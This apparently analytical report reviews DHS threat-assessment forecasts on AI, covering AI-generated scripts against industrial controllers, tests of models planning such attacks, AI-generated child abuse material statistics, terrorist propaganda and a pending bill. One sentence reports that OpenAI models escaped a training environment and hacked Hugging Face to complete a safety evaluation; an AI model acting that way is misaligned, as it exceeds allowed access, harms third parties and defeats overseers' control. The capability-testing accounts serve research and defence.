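In early August, dozens of water utilities in at least 12 states reported intrusions, allegedly by Iranian hackers. The hackers targeted programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run pumps and other equipment. They affected water pressure in some towns, and officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution. The Telegraph reported that Iranian-backed hackers had forced a British power plant to shut down for four days, with no effect on the country's wider electricity supply.

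The Chinese trade site CBINEWS reported on August 17 that there was no evidence that AI was used in the water attacks (*自主AI攻击逼近"动能灾难"红线，关键基础设施安全拉响警报*, 2026). Most of the victims were small community systems whose controllers were exposed to the internet with default or weak passwords. Chris Inglis, a former US national cyber director, said the flaws had been known for years.

Two days later, the National Security Agency, CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency issued a joint warning, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026). Hackers were using AI-generated scripts, disguised as legitimate monitoring tools, against Siemens controllers in the United States, mainly in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and agriculture, and commercial buildings. The agencies said the hackers were "likely" doing reconnaissance and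 preparing for later disruption. They reported no damage and did not attribute the activity to anyone, as Greig (2026) noted in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*.

*AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the AI-generated scripts targeted a type of device that had played a key role in the attacks on water systems. Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks also had "medium confidence" that the same group was behind the American and British attacks. But a shared type of device does not prove that the hackers who changed the water pressure used the scripts, and they may not have needed them, given the default passwords.

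In *AI-Generated Scripts Eliminate the Expertise Barrier for Attacking Industrial Control Systems*, Callahan calls the August warning the US government's first public confirmation that hackers were using such scripts against industrial equipment. I&A had made a similar claim about pipelines and railways in the 2024 edition, almost three years earlier. If Callahan is right, that claim doesn't count as confirmation, presumably because I&A gave no details that a reader could check.

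The August warning does show how AI reduces the expertise needed to attack this kind of target. Mueller told Sabin that hackers once had to obtain an industrial controller or study its technical manuals before they could attack it. CBINEWS quoted John Hultquist of Google's threat intelligence group as saying that industrial systems had been safe partly because few people understood them, and that weaker groups can now get that knowledge on request. The five agencies wrote that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to produce working attack scripts, which is a much larger effect than "incrementally" suggests.

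### What models can do in tests

Frenos, a company that tests the security of industrial systems, measured how well ten AI models could plan attacks on such systems. The researchers gave each model information about possible targets and an objective, and the model had to work out the steps. Across 2,520 attempts to construct a complete plan, the results varied enormously, as Sabin (2026) reported in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*:

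| Models | Share of attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| The three most successful models | roughly 90% |
| Three models that Frenos considered to be at the frontier | 17.9–31.9% |
| Strongest foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Strongest US open-weight model | 5.2% |

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, so its developer can't cut off an attacker's access. In that respect, the 36.2 percent figure is more worrying than the 90 percent figure. The gap may also close, because Frenos used a fairly simple setup and its chief technology officer, Harry Thomas, thought a better one would have given the models a greater advantage.

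These figures do not measure the chance of a successful attack, because the models wrote plans but did not carry them out against a working plant. Other researchers can't repeat the test because Frenos did not name the models, and the company sells services to the operators its results would alarm. A low score could also mean that a model refused to help, not that it lacked the ability. Still, *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) describes a separate report with a similar finding, that Claude could help hackers develop strategies against controllers used by water utilities.

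Older and freely available models can already do some of this. CBINEWS described a University of Toronto experiment in which researchers used an open-weight model from 2025 to build a worm, a program that spreads by itself. The worm moved through a test network by finding known vulnerabilities and configuration mistakes. Inglis concluded that defenders should worry less about frontier models than about those already on the market.

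According to CBINEWS, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a training environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to complete a safety evaluation. The DHS forecasts about hacking concern people who use AI as a tool, so they did not cover an attack that no person had ordered.

### How the official view moved

The Intelligence Community's annual assessments gave AI more prominence between 2024 and 2026, but mostly for reasons other than hacking. The 2024 assessment covered fake content, surveillance and the possible development of new chemical weapons, while the 2025 assessment focused more on the battlefield and competition with China, according to Defense One. The 2026 edition, released on March 18, added a chapter on technological challenges, according to BISI's *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*.

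In that chapter, ODNI (2026) called AI "a defining technology for the 21st century." It mentioned cyberattacks in only part of a sentence, which said AI has "the potential" to influence "offensive and defensive cyber operations" and also listed its uses in weapons design and uncrewed vehicles. Yet on the day ODNI published the assessment, Gabbard described an actual AI-assisted extortion campaign to senators. The National Interest (2026) gave the assessment a strong grade for its analysis of the cyber landscape but criticized it for hedging on specific operations that adversaries were already conducting.

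Later in the year, the agencies that deal directly with attacks described the threat in much more definite terms. In August, five of them called AI-generated scripts part of an "active threat" and "not a theoretical risk." By November, CISA was describing incidents it had handled.

### Whether "incrementally" was right

Those who think I&A's assessment was sober and correct can point to CISA's statement that AI has not changed the techniques hackers use. Experts quoted in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) argue that established security controls can manage the threat from AI agents. Consistent with that view, CISA advised organizations in November to install updates promptly, disconnect equipment from the internet where possible and strengthen their logins, all of which would have been good advice in 2024. It also recommended better detection of automated intrusions,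 in line with I&A's call for more automated defense.

That last recommendation is harder to follow in a water plant than in an office. Unexpected commands can disturb industrial equipment, and operators often can't test or upgrade it without risking an outage. According to CBINEWS, Ryan Whelan of the consulting firm Accenture thought in August 2026 that teams of AI agents able to counter attacks by themselves might be more than a year away.

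The opposing view is that I&A underrated the speed of change. Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, describes hackers who are becoming "AI agent babysitters" while the models attack by themselves. I&A had recognized that AI mainly saved hackers time and labor. If Anthropic's estimate is roughly right, the change by that measure was already more than incremental in 2025. Hackers' techniques and the physical damage they caused changed much less. Brian Proctor, chief executive of Frenos, warns that damage could follow with little further effort now that attackers have done the preparation, but his company could benefit from that warning and no case has been confirmed yet.

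On balance, "incrementally" was accurate about the techniques of 2025 but not about the labor behind them. The 2024 edition's language about larger and faster attacks went beyond the evidence it gave, but it was closer to what CISA reported in 2026. I&A was forecasting only one year ahead, so the attacks of 2026 don't count directly against the 2025 edition. But DHS has not published a 2026 edition, so "incrementally enhance" is still the series' most recent forecast on AI and hacking.

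## Child sexual abuse material, terrorism, and chemical and biological weapons

Most of what I&A wrote about AI concerned foreign influence and hacking. The 2024 edition does not mention AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM). It is unclear whether the 2025 edition does. MeriTalk's fairly detailed summary of that edition's AI warnings doesn't mention it, but the summary may have left it out.

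### What DHS knew about AI-generated abuse material

Other parts of DHS were already dealing with the problem. Homeland Security Investigations, the DHS agency that investigates cross-border crime, has a Cyber Crimes Center that works on child exploitation. Michael Prado, the center's deputy assistant director, said that reports involving child exploitation and generative AI had risen sharply in the first half of 2025, according to NBC News. Gülen (2025) reported in *DHS uses AI to detect AI-generated child abuse material* that by September 2025, DHS investigators were using AI tools to distinguish AI-generated images from those of real victims. DHS also produced a 99-page document on hostile uses of generative AI, which, according to ExecutiveGov, includes ways to reduce the risks from digital forgeries. Meanwhile, current and former government employees told The Verge that President Trump's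 immigration crackdown threatened to strain investigations into online crimes against children, because agents were being moved to other work or given extra cases.

Offenders often start with a picture of a real child, which they may have taken in public or copied from social media. Some use the altered image for blackmail. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American nonprofit that collects reports of child exploitation, has seen cases in which a child refused to send a nude picture, so the offender made one with AI and used it to threaten the child. Offenders also turn old abuse images into new ones, so people whose abuse ended years ago become victims again. In 2024 and 2025, investigators identified more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated CSAM, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. In many of those cases, the offender was someone in the child's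 life.

Other images show no real child, but they still make real victims harder to find. An investigator may spend days looking for a child who does not exist, or dismiss a photograph of a real child as synthetic. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organization that finds abuse images online and works to remove them, says in *Harm without limits* (2026) that some images are so realistic that its analysts can recognize them as synthetic only because they know the victim and know that the event never happened. This method does not work when nobody has identified the child.

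Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025) argue in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that people who consider AI-generated CSAM less harmful than other CSAM, because nobody is directly abused to make it, overlook the altered images of real children and the use of AI in grooming and extortion. The case for lesser harm works, at best, for images with no link to any real child. The IWF disputes it even for those images because it thinks viewing them raises the risk of abuse in person. This causal claim is harder to prove than the harm to a child whose face is in the picture.

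### What the figures count

American companies must report suspected CSAM to NCMEC's CyberTipline. Reports linked to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, but most of that increase has nothing to do with AI-generated images.

The confusion began in July 2025, when The New York Times reported that companies had filed 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet. Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that Amazon had sent 380,000 of these reports after scanning its AI training data for files that matched a database of known abuse images. The reporting form had a single "Generative AI" box, which companies ticked for old photographs in training data as well as for newly generated images. Amazon said that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material,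 and that it had set the matching so loosely that many were false alarms. At least 78 percent of the half-year's AI-related reports therefore involved no AI-generated CSAM.

For six months, reporters and Senate staff repeated the larger figure as if it measured AI-generated images. The sharp rise Prado described covered the same half-year, so if he was relying on NCMEC's count, Amazon accounted for most of it. The jump should have looked odd, because Amazon and its subsidiaries had filed only 64,195 reports of any kind in 2024, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026).

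NCMEC has since published a breakdown. In all of 2025, Amazon's AI division filed 1.1 million reports with no information that police could act on. Without those, about 400,000 AI-linked reports remain, less than 2 percent of the 21.3 million reports of all kinds that NCMEC counts in *The Work Never Stops* (2026). In more than 145,000 of the remaining reports, users had run abuse files through AI tools without a text prompt. In another 30,000 or so, they had uploaded a file and typed a request for abuse material. Only about 7,000 reports concerned people who had generated or possessed AI-generated CSAM. NCMEC says more than 133,000 reports were too vague to classify, though EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) puts the number at more than 200,000.

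Pfefferkorn concluded that there were in fact very few reports of AI-generated CSAM. That conclusion may understate the amount of material, because one report can contain many files and companies often fail to label the synthetic ones. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff labeled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that submitted files labeled only about 11,000.

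The IWF counts something narrower, the images and videos that its own analysts have looked at and judged criminal under British law.

| Figure | Period | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 2025 | Reports with any link to generative AI, including Amazon's | NCMEC |
| More than 7,000 | 2025 | Reports of users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | NCMEC |
| More than 158,000 | 2023–2025 | Files that NCMEC staff labeled as AI-generated | NCMEC |
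| 491 | 2025 | Reports in which analysts found realistic AI-generated CSAM | IWF |
| 8,029 | 2025 | Images and videos that analysts confirmed as criminal | IWF |

The IWF's total grew by about 14 percent in 2025, while the number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443. The number of still images must therefore have fallen, from about 7,000 in 2024 to about 4,500. The IWF suggests in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* that offenders may have switched to video as free video models became available. It also cautions that its counts depend on where its analysts look and what the public reports.

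In the first half of 2026, the IWF found 6,310 AI-generated images, 40 percent more than the 4,512 it found in all of 2025, as Pandey (2026) reported in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%, 2026 Half-Year Figures Top Entire*. Although 2025 was a low year for still images, the IWF found nearly as many in those six months as in all of 2024.

Children's own reports are a useful check because they don't depend on where analysts search. Report Remove, a British service that helps children get sexual images of themselves taken offline, received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to ESCB's *Hundreds of British under 18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*. These numbers are small, and the increase may partly reflect more children hearing of the service. But the IWF's numbers are rising too, and together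 they make it hard to doubt that the problem is growing, though nobody has a good estimate of its size.

### Why the assessments gave it little space

Timing probably explains the omission from the 2024 edition. The IWF began monitoring AI-generated material in early 2023 and published its first report on the subject that October, a month after the edition came out. *Artificial intelligence and child sexual abuse* (2025), an Australian review of academic research published up to March 2024, found 33 studies of how AI could help detect or investigate abuse and none of how offenders used it.

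By October 2024, when DHS released the 2025 edition, that excuse was weaker. The IWF had published two reports, and NCMEC was on its way to receiving 67,000 AI-related reports for the year. If I&A still left the subject out, the assessment's purpose is the likelier reason. The public safety section of the 2024 edition had no heading for child exploitation of any kind. I&A mostly writes about organized adversaries, whereas a person who makes these images may be a relative or classmate of the child.

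This reason isn't fully convincing either, because I&A gave two pages to the fentanyl trade, which is also a crime with no political aim. Local police are among the assessment's intended readers, and they are more likely to come across a faked image of a local schoolgirl than a Chinese influence campaign. I&A may also not have asked its colleagues in the Cyber Crimes Center. Auditors found that I&A had no process for locating specialists elsewhere in DHS.

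### Terrorist groups and domestic extremists

The 2024 edition described extremists getting better at work that generative AI makes easier, without mentioning AI. Some racially motivated extremists had improved the quality of their videos and online magazines. ISIS-Khorasan, a regional branch of the Islamic State, had gained prominence partly by releasing propaganda in English. I&A may have had no sign that AI was involved in either case.

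A year later, I&A expected foreign terrorist groups and domestic extremists to use AI "to support their operations, messaging, and recruitment," as MeriTalk quoted it. Those categories cover most of what such groups do, and I&A did not indicate which use would come first or matter most. A single AI-generated recruitment poster would confirm part of the forecast. The security company Recorded Future made a more informative forecast for 2025. It thought American extremists were very likely to adopt generative AI faster, along with drones and 3D printing, but that their tactics were unlikely to change much in the short term.

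The evidence since then is strongest for propaganda. A November 2025 report from the House Committee on Homeland Security says that ISIS, al-Qaeda, Hezbollah and Hamas use generative AI to automate and amplify their propaganda "on a massive scale," but it gives no figures or examples. A year later, EconoTimes wrote that European Union reports had found "unprecedented" use of AI in terrorist propaganda. Terrorists publish their propaganda, so researchers can collect it and look for signs of AI. Evidence of AI use in attack planning is mostly in seized phones and chatbot logs, which the public rarely sees. The public record may therefore understate the use of AI in operations, the first item on I&A's list.

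Evidence that terrorists use AI in propaganda also doesn't show whether it wins them recruits. Foreign influence campaigns are hard to judge for the same reason. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, Subrahmanian (2026) expects AI to lower the barriers to propaganda, recruitment and planning but not to transform terrorism overnight. Subrahmanian also expects AI to strengthen the tools of counterterrorism agencies, with some risk of excessive surveillance.

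### A bill to require yearly assessments

Congress has considered a bill, the Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act (H.R. 1736), that would require DHS to report on this subject within a year of the bill becoming law and then annually for five more years. Its sponsor, Representative August Pfluger of Texas, said that terrorism had evolved "into a digital battlefield," according to Texas Scorecard's *Legislation to Combat AI Threats by Terrorists Unanimously Passes US House*.

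The bill would fix some of the weaknesses of the Homeland Threat Assessment. DHS would have to analyze incidents from the previous calendar year in which terrorists used or tried to use generative AI, which would give later forecasts a baseline. It would also have to post the unclassified part of its report online, without any information marked "For Official Use Only," the marking on the unpublished draft of the 2026 Homeland Threat Assessment. The Congressional Budget Office expected the work to cost less than $500,000 through 2030 (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act*, 2025). That would pay for writing the reports but for little new intelligence gathering.

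The bill, however, covers only incidents in which terrorists used AI to spread their message and recruit, or to develop or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It would not cover an attacker who used a chatbot to plan a shooting or build an ordinary bomb, even though I&A had mentioned bomb-making instructions as something chatbot safeguards are meant to block. The phrase "a foreign terrorist organization or individual" also leaves it unclear whether DHS would have to cover Americans with no foreign ties, although I&A's forecast for 2025 explicitly included domestic extremists.

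The committee approved the bill by 21 votes to 0 in September 2025, and the House passed it by voice vote on November 19. The Senate referred it to committee the next day. Senators Rick Scott and Cynthia Lummis introduced a companion bill in June 2026, which went to the same committee. As of September 2026, LegiScan, which tracks legislation, listed no further action on either bill. Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless the Senate acts first.

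### Chemical and biological weapons

I&A devoted one sentence of the 2024 edition to AI and weapons of mass destruction, warning that the growing use of AI in science, especially in biotechnology, "raises the potential for deliberate and incidental creation" of new chemicals that could endanger public health. The sentence appears in a box on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. I&A expected these threats to persist but their deliberate use against the United States to be limited.

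"Raises the potential" is not a term on the official probability scale, and it would be true of almost any advance in chemistry. I&A also put deliberate and incidental creation in the same sentence, although they are quite different problems. Governments treat deliberate creation as a weapons problem and try to keep help away from would-be attackers. Incidental creation is a matter of laboratory safety, because a researcher who comes across a toxic compound while looking for something else has every reason to cooperate with rules. I&A did not say which it thought more likely, or whether it had terrorists, foreign governments or ordinary laboratories in mind.

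It is also odd that I&A singled out biotechnology and then warned only about chemicals. The same box mentions the spread of laboratories that work with dangerous pathogens but does not connect them with AI. The edition does not address whether AI makes biological weapons easier to develop.

DHS addressed the wider question in a separate 2024 report on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed a month after the 2024 edition appeared, had told the department to evaluate how people might misuse AI to develop such weapons and to recommend ways of overseeing the riskiest models. This advice was for the president, who could act before anyone had built a weapon, whereas the police and local officials who read the yearly assessment can do little about the design of an AI model.
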